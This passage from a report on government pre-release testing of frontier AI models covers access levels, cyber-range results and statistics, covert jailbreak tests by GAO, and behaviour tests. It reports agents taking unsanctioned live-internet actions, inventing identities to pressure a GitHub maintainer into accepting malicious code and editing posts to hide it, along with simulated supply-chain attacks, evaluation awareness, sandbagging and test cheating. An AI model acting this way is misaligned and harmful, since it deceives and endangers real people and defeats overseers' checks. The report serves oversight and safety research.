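Later evidence mostly supports Casper and colleagues, but it comes from models whose weights anyone can download. Researchers who could examine and alter those models found harmful behaviours and weaknesses that prompts alone had missed. According to the access study by Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tested a closed model with full white-box access as of January 2026. It is reasonable to expect the methods to work on closed models too, but developers can fairly say that nobody has measured the benefit.

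The same study proposes three levels of access, each of which includes everything in the level below:

- The first level gives testers ordinary queries, checkpoints, reduced-safeguard versions and the model's reasoning, with basic information about its training. It may be enough for a minor update.
- Testers at the second level can retrain the model and see log-probabilities and the filters' responses. This suits a model with a significant jump in ability.
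- The third level adds the model's internal workings, detailed information about the training data and the developer's full test reports. The study reserves it for exceptional jumps in ability, for release decisions that depend on the result, or for cases where technical tools can protect the developer's secrets.

Charnock and colleagues count access to model versions with reduced safeguards as black-box access because testers still see only the model's outputs. They class retraining as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues say it needs at least de facto white-box access. Readers therefore can't learn much from a statement that an evaluator had "grey-box access" unless it lists what the evaluator could do.

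According to the study, the second level of access is achievable now, and the security risks seem manageable. That level is a sensible target for a state tester, but lack of time may be the more urgent problem. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Apollo and UK AISI had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With less than about three weeks, testers usually have to rely on existing tests and can't build new ones or repeat those that failed. Deeper access partly makes up for the lack of time, since testers can use log-probabilities to get a reliable result from fewer queries, but they also need time to use that access.

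### The American agreements

The American institute announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 the institute, by then called CAISI, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

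CAISI's agreements with developers cover evaluations before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. The announcement doesn't specify how many of the models were unreleased or at what stage of development CAISI received them.

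CAISI also convenes the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies who regularly give it feedback. Officials from across government can also take part in the evaluations. This helps with the shortage of specialists in any one office. For example, a computer scientist at CAISI can test a model with questions about nuclear material, but may need a colleague from another department to judge the answers.

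The agreements support testing in classified environments. This is harder to arrange than ordinary testing, because officials can't type secret questions into a company's normal service. Either the model has to run on secure government computers, or people with security clearance have to test it in a protected part of the developer's system. NIST's announcement doesn't specify which arrangement the companies accepted.

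It has since become harder to tell how much testing takes place. In August 2026 Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems, according to *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press report carried by América TeVé.

### The British arrangements

In February 2024, six months before the Americans announced their first agreements, Britain's AISI reported that it had begun testing advanced systems before deployment. It too relies on voluntary agreements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make companies share their models.

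In ordinary times this has given the institute quick access to important models. It released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model (The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). In October 2026 it was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the only model the AI minister named when he described its current work (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). In a letter that September, the institute mentioned "long-standing arrangements to test models from major AI developers" and daily contact with companies (The Tribune, *Build machines that serve us*).

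When the British and American teams tested safeguards, OpenAI and Anthropic gave both teams several versions of their filters, along with details such as how the filters were built, what scores they assigned and which vulnerabilities staff already knew about. This is much more access than ordinary queries provide, and it lets a small team concentrate on likely weak points.

The main difference is political, because nearly all the companies UK AISI relies on are American and the US government can interrupt its access. It did so in September 2026 before reversing the policy, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. British ministers have so far kept the voluntary system, although in August the AI minister declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

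### Theft, trade secrets and delay

Developers worry most about theft of the weights. When a tester works remotely, the developer has to send passwords or keys over the internet, and attackers who break into the tester's network could use them to reach the model. A dishonest tester could also use a version with reduced safeguards to plan a cyberattack. To reduce these risks, the developer can keep the model on its own servers, give testers temporary accounts and record everything they do. For deeper access, testers can work at the developer's offices on its machines.

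Outsiders already get restricted access to confidential material in other fields. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank must provide a lockable office, and inspectors get read-only access to the relevant systems. In American patent cases, experts examine source code on a secured computer at the office of the code owner's lawyers, who log each visit and do not let copies leave.

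Trade secrets are harder to protect because testers learn some of them by doing their work. A tester who can see a model's log-probabilities may be able to calculate its size and part of its design. Testers who work with several companies may also carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. Developers can limit each tester to the information needed for the task, use confidentiality agreements and ask for a waiting period before the tester joins a competitor. Certain senior American bank examiners must wait one year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. A similar rule would suit AI testing teams because they hire from the same small group of specialists as the developers.

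Executive Order 14409 makes the government's access subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, gives more detailed guidance, comparing types of access with the risks they bring and suggesting protections. Researchers are also working on secure enclaves, sealed parts of a processor that could let testers analyse a model without seeing its secrets. These are still awkward to use and need to handle very large computations more efficiently.

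Delay is the concern that conflicts most directly with good testing, because testers need time to find less obvious problems. A long test holds up a release and takes up the time of the developer's engineers, lawyers and security staff. Standard contracts, a single contact person and agreeing the terms well before a model is ready all save some of that effort. Agreeing the terms early may be the most useful thing the American agreements do.

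Developers also fear that a tester's records could end up in court. A US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments suggests that testers tell the developer about any demand for their records, unless the law forbids it, and ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential.

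## How does a government team test for dangerous capabilities?

A capability evaluation turns a general concern, such as whether a model could break into a company's network, into a task with a result that someone can check. UK AISI has described its cyber tests in some detail. The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack already mentioned, is an example of how a team goes from a concern to a published result.

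### From a feared harm to a task

Testers start by describing who might cause harm, what that attacker wants and what currently gets in the way. They might picture a criminal group that has got into one computer at a company but lacks the skill to reach the valuable data. A useful test then measures how much the model helps with the part of the attack that the group can't manage alone.

The simplest cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player exploits a weakness in a system to find a hidden piece of text. They take few resources to run and are easy to mark. UK AISI grades its puzzles by the skill a person would need to solve them, from little security knowledge (a data analyst, for example) to expert. In a 2026 comparison of models, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 of these puzzles.

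A puzzle tests only one skill, though, while real attackers need to use many in the right order. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how the institute moved from adapting public puzzles to building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with several kinds of computer and some defensive software. Its staff design the ranges around the harms they worry about.

In The Last Ones, the model starts with access to an imaginary company's network and has to get sensitive data out of a protected database. This takes 32 steps, and each one adds another chance to fail. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and can't retry completes all 32 in about 19 per cent of runs (0.95 to the power of 32). At 98 per cent per step, it completes them in 52 per cent. Models can retry many steps, so completion depends less strictly on per-step reliability than these figures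 suggest, but a modest gain in reliability can still turn a model that rarely finishes into one that often does.

### The human baseline

Officials can interpret a model's score better when they know how well a person could do the same task. The estimate that The Last Ones would take a person 20 hours gives a rough idea of how much skilled labour a successful model could replace, but it doesn't predict how fast the model would work. According to Digital Today, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 needed 10 minutes and 22 seconds for a task that could take a human expert about 12 hours.

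Testers can also put different tasks on one scale by measuring how long each takes a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task, on this scale, that it completes with a chosen reliability. A model with a two-hour horizon at 80 per cent reliability completes about four in five tasks that take an expert two hours.

The scale is inexact. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, UK AISI concedes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, yet easily complete others that people find hard. The private evaluator Irregular had a similar problem with its difficulty labels. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older model GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 per cent of the "Easy" challenges and 17 per cent of the "Hard" ones. That difference could be chance, but if the labels had matched how difficult the tasks were for the model, its success rate would have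 been clearly lower on the "Hard" challenges.

### Getting the model's best performance

Testers then try to get the model's best possible performance, which they call elicitation. A serious attacker would give the model good tools and plenty of time, so a test without them could miss an ability. For The Last Ones, the testers connect the model to standard security software and let it work in a loop, in which it chooses an action, sees the result and decides what to do next. A run can produce more text than the model can handle at once, so the software condenses the earlier history during the run, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

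The testers also set a limit on tokens, the fragments of text, often shorter than a word, that a model reads and writes. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run. The performance of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, and the testers expected it to do better with more tokens. AISI later found that raising such limits changes both the measured ability of AI agents and how fast the best models seem to be advancing, so a published score is hard to interpret without knowing the token limit.

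### Scoring an attempt

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Counting steps as well as complete attacks let the testers distinguish Opus 4.6, which never finished, from a model that failed at the first step.

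The team also has to check how a model got its score, because a model that finds a shortcut the designers overlooked may not have the skill they wanted to measure. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. To help with these checks, the institute has built software that helps its staff read the long records of what an agent did.

Testers need to examine failures just as closely. In April, Mythos could not complete Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. But it got stuck in the office IT part of the network, so the failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

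### What ten attempts can show

A model may succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so testers repeat each test. In May 2026, a newer version of Mythos completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

The newer Mythos succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and the old one in 3 of 10, but that is too few attempts to establish that the newer one is twice as good. Statisticians express the uncertainty as a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true success rate at least 95 times in 100. The exact interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent for 3 successes in 10, and from about 26 to 88 per cent for 6 in 10.

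The two intervals overlap a lot, and if both versions had the same true success rate, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 37 per cent of the time. To have a four in five chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30 and 60 per cent, the testers would need about 42 attempts with each version. The results on The Last Ones alone don't prove that the newer Mythos is better, but it probably is, since it also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

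Small samples matter even more when a model fails every attempt. A model with a true success rate of *p* fails ten times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 26 per cent. Ten failures in ten attempts are therefore consistent with a true success rate of up to about 26 per cent (the one-sided 95 per cent bound), and five failures in five with a rate of up to about 45 per cent. A team needs 59 failures in a row to get the bound below 5 per cent, and 299 to get it below 1 per cent.

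For a release decision, one genuine success settles whether the model can do the task under those conditions. Once Mythos had completed the attack, it mattered little to Anthropic's decision whether the true rate was 30 or 60 per cent. A string of failures settles much less, because an attacker can try again. With a success rate of only 5 per cent, someone who makes 50 attempts has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. (A real company might notice the early failures, so this overstates the risk somewhat.)

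A developer that wants to release a model because it failed a test ten times should check how far it got in each attempt. Ten runs that all stopped at step 5 are more reassuring than ten that included two near misses at step 30. If the answer is still unclear, the testers should run more attempts. UK AISI has published a tool that continues a test where the results are uncertain and stops it where they are already precise.

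These intervals describe how often the model would succeed on the same simulated network. They do not account for differences between networks, so even a thousand attempts at The Last Ones would not give the model's success rate against real companies.

### Comparing the result with a threshold

Someone has to decide how much ability is too much before anyone can act on a test result. In its April post on Mythos, UK AISI described what the model did and advised companies to improve their basic security, but it did not name a threshold. Developers set their own thresholds, and OpenAI rates its two newest Astra models at the "critical" level for cybersecurity.

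Under Executive Order 14409, the United States uses a benchmark, or standard set of tests, with a classified threshold to determine whether a model counts as a covered frontier model. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model could pass them and still be dangerous in biology. Stanciuc described them as assessments of offensive hacking ability. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order itself doesn't define a covered frontier model and leaves unclear who will do the technical work and with what resources.

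The public doesn't know which tasks the benchmark contains, how many attempts a model gets, what its token budget is or what the threshold score is. Secrecy prevents developers from training a model on the questions, but it also means outside researchers can't tell whether the benchmark has become too easy, as Britain's public tests did within months. The Congressional Research Service warned that narrow criteria or a review that is too short could let dangerous models through.

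### Reporting the result

UK AISI's next major report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), shows how much the conditions of a test can matter. It covers a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design and found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that the testers had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

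GPT-6.2 Astra solved the cybersecurity simulation in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 attempts that it finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time.

| Reported | Model | Range | Completed | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
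| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

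The success counts don't distinguish the two Astra models, but GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Several headlines gave a figure of five hours, which was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. At $429 each, the 59 attempts needed for a 5 per cent bound would cost about $25,000, which is little for a government. Testers can save time by running many attempts at once. UK AISI must have done so with GPT-6.2 Astra, because it tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November.

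The report also described the test's limits. The simulated company had automated protection on its computers but no security team to respond to an attack, and no cloud services or real users. The developer's cyber safeguards were off. The testers had also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into. The result is therefore evidence of what the models can do once they are inside a network. The next version of the range will also test attacks that start outside the network.

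UK AISI called the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That fairly describes the models' skill, since bigger budgets, better tools or human guidance might have improved it. But the router mistake made this test easier than its designers intended.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks without human help.

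### The trend figures and what overtook them

A single result dates quickly, so UK AISI also tracks how models change over time. In December 2025 it published AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on two years of research on more than 30 systems. The government summarised the main figures in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*:

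- Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025.
- In 2025 a model completed an expert-level cyber task for the first time. Such tasks can require up to ten years of experience.
- In software engineering, models succeeded at over 40 per cent of tasks that take a person an hour, up from under 5 per cent two years before.
- The length of some cyber tasks that models could complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months.

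The cyber figures were out of date within months. In February 2026 UK AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7 months, which means the length of task grows 5.9-fold in a year rather than 2.8-fold. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. By April, Mythos was succeeding at 73 per cent of expert-level tasks.

Both models completed nearly all of the longest tasks in the older set used to measure time horizons, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The longest of those tasks takes a person 12 hours, so UK AISI could not tell at what task length the models would start to fail. It was also unsure whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a new trend. The Zero Energy result makes it less likely that they were exceptions, but it comes from a different kind of test and can't be used to calculate a new doubling time.

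Models that anyone can download have also moved closer to the best closed ones. In 2026 AISI found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Haigh expects open models to match the Astra models' cyber skills during 2027, so testing a closed model now also helps a government learn what downloadable models may be able to do within about a year.

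### What differs in biology and chemistry

To test hacking ability, a team can have a model attack a simulated company and see whether it breaks in. Letting anyone finish a biological or chemical weapon would be irresponsible, so testers measure parts of the work and judge how far those parts together would go toward making one.

Written questions are the quickest test. The team gives the model hundreds of questions, marks the answers automatically and compares the score with human scientists' scores. By late 2025 models were outperforming PhD-level researchers on scientific knowledge tests, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology. But laboratory work also takes practical skill and the ability to work out why an experiment failed.

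Longer written tasks come closer to that. A tester might ask the model to plan an experiment or explain why one failed, and a specialist marks the answer. This is slower and more expensive, and it depends on specialists who can spot an error that would ruin the experiment.

Trials with novices are the most direct test of whether a model would help an amateur. Researchers randomly split people with little laboratory training into two groups and give both the same harmless task, which requires techniques that a dangerous project would also need. One group can use only the internet, and the other can also use the model. The difference in their success rates is the model's "uplift", the help it gives beyond what people could find for themselves.

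These trials need many people. Suppose each group has 20 novices, of whom 4 succeed with the internet and 8 succeed with the model. The success rate has doubled, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 30 per cent of the time. The researchers would need about 80 people in each group to have a four in five chance of detecting a real rise from 20 to 40 per cent. They can run many copies of a model at once, but each novice needs a laboratory bench, supervision and perhaps weeks of time. The developer of a frontier model may have replaced it before the trial ends.

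The government reported in its 2025 summary that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not do before, but it gave no figures. The claim is plausible, but it is weaker public evidence than the cyber results, which include the number of attempts and the budgets.

UK AISI also studies specialised biological AI tools, such as models that work with proteins. In October 2026 it reported tests of whether general coding agents could rebuild published tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools gives less protection, even when the general model contains little information about making a weapon.

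### What a reassuring result can miss

A model may fail a dangerous task only because it had too few tokens or no human guidance. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the limit that UK AISI set for its shorter tasks. The model succeeded every time, but under that limit it would almost certainly have failed. Help Net Security noted that the institute did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, who might steer them past a mistake.

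Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to fix with money. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed it in 2025. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside a sealed environment on the institute's research platform. Despite the team's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Testers can remove the clues they find, but they can't be sure they have found them all.

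A model that recognises a test can still give an accurate capability score, since it may know that a network is simulated and still do its best to break in. But the score will be too low if the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In work published in December 2025, UK AISI tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging through an auditing game, where one team hides a problem in some models and another tries to find it. Retraining a model can also bring out an ability it has been hiding. So far UK AISI has reported more about models that cheat to get a higher score than about models that fail on purpose. This is somewhat reassuring, but successful sandbagging would look like an ordinary failure.

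If test answers leak into a model's training data, the model will usually look more capable than it is, which produces a false alarm rather than false reassurance. This can still mislead officials, for example by making an old model look as good as a newer one. A developer who knows the questions could also train the model to fail them. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain the Zero Energy result, because the testers had built the range themselves, had never used it before and kept internet access off.

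Tests also become too easy. Once two models both score close to 100 per cent on a test, it can't show which is more dangerous, or by how much. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. UK AISI estimated in February that the length of task a model can handle doubles every 4.7 months, so a range designed to be just beyond today's models may be too easy by the day it opens. Harder tests exist. On Irregular's set of challenges with real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" tasks but none in the "Elite" tier above them.

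## How does it test safeguards and unprompted harmful behaviour, and keep the tests contained?

The Zero Energy results show what two OpenAI models could do with their cyber safeguards off. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that such results don't reflect performance in public use, where the safeguards are on. To learn how a released model will behave, a government also needs safeguard tests, which measure how hard it is to make the model help with something harmful, and behaviour tests, which check for harmful behaviour that nobody asked for.

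A capability evaluation can establish that a model is able to write code to break into a server. In a safeguard test, testers pose as criminals and try to get the model to give them that code. In a behaviour test, they give the model a legitimate job, such as repairing one server, and watch whether it breaks into another to do it. A model can do well on one of these two tests and badly on the other, because a filter for suspicious requests may not flag an innocent one. OpenAI made the same distinction when it planned its precautions for GPT-6 Astra. It had to stop malicious people from using the model for attacks, and also stop the model itself from acting without authorisation.

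### How long a safeguard holds

An attacker can keep trying and learn from each refusal, so the share of harmful requests that a model refuses is a poor guide to security, though it is easy to measure.

Red teams therefore measure the time and effort that skilled people need to defeat the safeguards. They agree on a set of harmful requests and on what would count as a useful answer. Then they try to get such answers until they succeed or run out of time, and record the hours, computing power and expertise they used. They also record how widely the bypass works, since one that works on a single question is less serious than one that works across a whole field. A specialist has to read the answers, because a model that has stopped refusing may still give wrong ones.

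In its December 2025 trends report, UK AISI found that the time its red team needed to bypass safeguards had risen from minutes to hours between one generation of models and the next. That is real progress, but a few hours of expert work is little effort for a criminal group, and if the method spreads, only the first attacker has to do it. How quickly the developer notices and closes the bypass also matters. Equally skilled outsiders would probably need longer than UK AISI's testers, because developers have given the testers details of their filters.

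### The covert American tests

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, ran covert tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its investigators randomly assigned two of the platforms to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and the other two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released to the public in November 2026, describes the tests.

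All four platforms resisted in some way, such as by refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators got past these measures with common techniques and obtained usable information from each platform in under 12 hours. They did not publish their prompts or methods, or reveal which platform produced which plan.

The 12-hour figure covers getting material for a whole attack plan, so it can't serve as another point in UK AISI's trend. But it suggests that in spring 2026 people didn't need unusual skill to defeat the safeguards on these subjects.

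One plan gave the wrong date for its target event, and others included inaccurate maps or missed physical barriers, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that the investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together. After consulting experts and visiting sites, they judged the plans largely viable, although for safety reasons they did not test every instruction.

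GAO's claim about speed is less well supported. GAO conceded that the details were not new but said that plans that could have taken weeks or months took hours with AI, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*. No second group attempted the same task with only a search engine. Anthropic raised this objection in its reply, and GAO answered that a controlled comparison would be useful but was outside the scope of its work. Without one, the tests can't show how much the platforms helped.

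GAO also agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results did not support comparisons between platforms. Each platform faced only one scenario, and all four tests ended the same way. Still, one successful attempt to bypass a platform's safeguards is enough to show that they could fail.

OpenAI later reran the requests behind 325 ChatGPT responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer answers. Nobody outside the company has verified this. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, OpenAI judged that three of the original responses fell short of its policies. If those were the only failures, the failure rate was below 1 per cent. The investigators still got information they considered usable in an attack.

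### Covert and cooperative tests compared

The developers didn't know about GAO's tests, so the investigators used the models as customers do, with the filters and account monitoring running. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat histories, though GAO couldn't tell whether the deletions were safeguards or errors. A cooperative test on a developer's own servers could easily miss suspensions and deletions like these, because the developer knows who is using the account.

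But covert testers see only the product's responses, so they often can't tell which layer of protection failed. The developer also finds out late. In October, months after the tests, Anthropic was still asking GAO for enough detail to reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. By then all four companies said they had improved their products, so the findings described versions many customers no longer used.

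In a cooperative test before release, testers can check each filter separately and send any prompt that exposes a failure straight to the engineers, who can fix the problem before any customer has the model. Cooperative testing is therefore better for reducing risk, while covert testing gives better evidence of the risk that remains after release. A government can do both, since its testers can buy access to a chatbot as easily as any customer.

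### Agents on the live internet

Behaviour tests are harder to design because the testers don't know in advance what the model might do. One of the most informative examples was an accident in July 2026, when UK AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one in 122 runs across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that staff had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Staff had also switched off the cyber classifiers, the developers' filters against hacking.

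According to OpenAI, the instructions identified the simulated networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. They did not explain how the agents could use the internet. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. AISI attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to a single GPT-5.6 Sol run, which gives the following breakdown:

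| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. In another case, an agent left messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. Later agents found the messages and reused accounts the first agent had left behind.

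The rates in the table, 21 per cent of runs for Mythos 5 and 3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, are not reliable estimates of how often each model misbehaves. The usual statistics assume that one run doesn't affect another, but some agents built on the work of earlier ones. Most of the actions also came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

The testers had also misconfigured some prompts, so the task seemed impossible to complete within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but it doesn't consider this a full explanation, because in some runs agents broke the rules even with the right instructions. AISI also couldn't determine when the agents recognised that their targets were real.

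### The same test in a simulation

Two months later, UK AISI tested for the same behaviour without giving the model access to real systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests with Petri, a tool that uses language models to simulate the whole scenario. When the model under test runs a command or posts a comment, another model generates the response. The testers again switched off the cyber classifiers, and they ran the tests before Astra's public release.

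They looked mainly for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that the real target relies on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed one in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra also created fake identities to deceive the simulated developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

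If UK AISI ran Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol equally often, it must have run each at least 48 times to get those percentages. At 48 runs each, Astra would have attacked 14 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 3 times. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1 per cent of the time, so the difference between the two models is probably real in these scenarios. The result for GPT-5.5 is less certain, because even 48 runs without an attack would be consistent with a true attack rate of up to about 6 per cent.

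The testers then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated internet targets. Clearer instructions would therefore probably have helped in July, but a tester can't rely on them to contain a model.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking is an improvement, but it gives little protection if the model takes a vague answer as a yes. A company that leaves an agent to work overnight could easily set up the same kind of reply.

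OpenAI's own tests were more favourable to Astra. In realistic browsing and office settings, OpenAI found it significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or getting round controls. The two results are compatible, because a model can behave better at office work but worse when given a hacking task with its filters removed. Anyone comparing the models needs both results, and a developer that published only its own would leave out the less favourable one.

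### What carries over to ordinary use

These behaviour tests don't measure how often a model misbehaves for ordinary customers. Few customers ask a model to attack a network, and those who do normally face the filters that UK AISI turned off. OpenAI designed Astra's standard safeguards to block this kind of attack.

The simulation is useful for comparing models because testers can repeat it many times under the same conditions without endangering anyone. Its main weakness is that a model may behave differently if it notices signs that it is in a simulation. The testers also drew on earlier incidents, so they were mostly looking for kinds of failure that had already happened. UK AISI describes spotting entirely new kinds as an urgent, unsolved problem.

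The July runs provide stronger evidence that the behaviour can happen outside a simulation, because the GitHub maintainers were real people. These runs matter most for developers, security firms and others who run capable agents with weakened filters. GAO tested the products as sold, which is closer to ordinary use, but its investigators were trying to misuse them. To find out how often an agent goes wrong in normal work, a government would probably need developers' records of real use.

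### How the July tests reached real people

The July runs were also a containment failure by a state tester, UK AISI. The title of its report refers to "unsanctioned agent behaviour", but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote more bluntly that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". He was right to hold the institute responsible, since it had opened the internet connection, switched off the filters and left the runs without dedicated live monitoring.

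The people affected included the project's maintainers and other GitHub users. An agent also sent messages and files to people through an online file-transfer service to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. A maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that some actions had a limited effect outside the test and that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented worse outcomes.

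The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but the institute did not notice it until the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began checking within minutes, and within an hour of the alert staff had stopped every run and isolated the affected machines. The alert depended on luck, because the agent had used Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub. If it had used an ordinary connection, the alert might have come later or not at all.

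UK AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and says it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as the models improved. It already restricted network traffic in its other evaluations. After the incident it began building similar controls into its cyber ranges, along with live monitoring that can block actions. Staff now have to justify internet access for each test, and the institute is adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. It also said it planned to work with METR on an outside review.

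The misconfigured router in the Zero Energy tests that autumn was another setup error, but it put no outsiders at risk because the range had no internet access.

### Other tests that reached real companies

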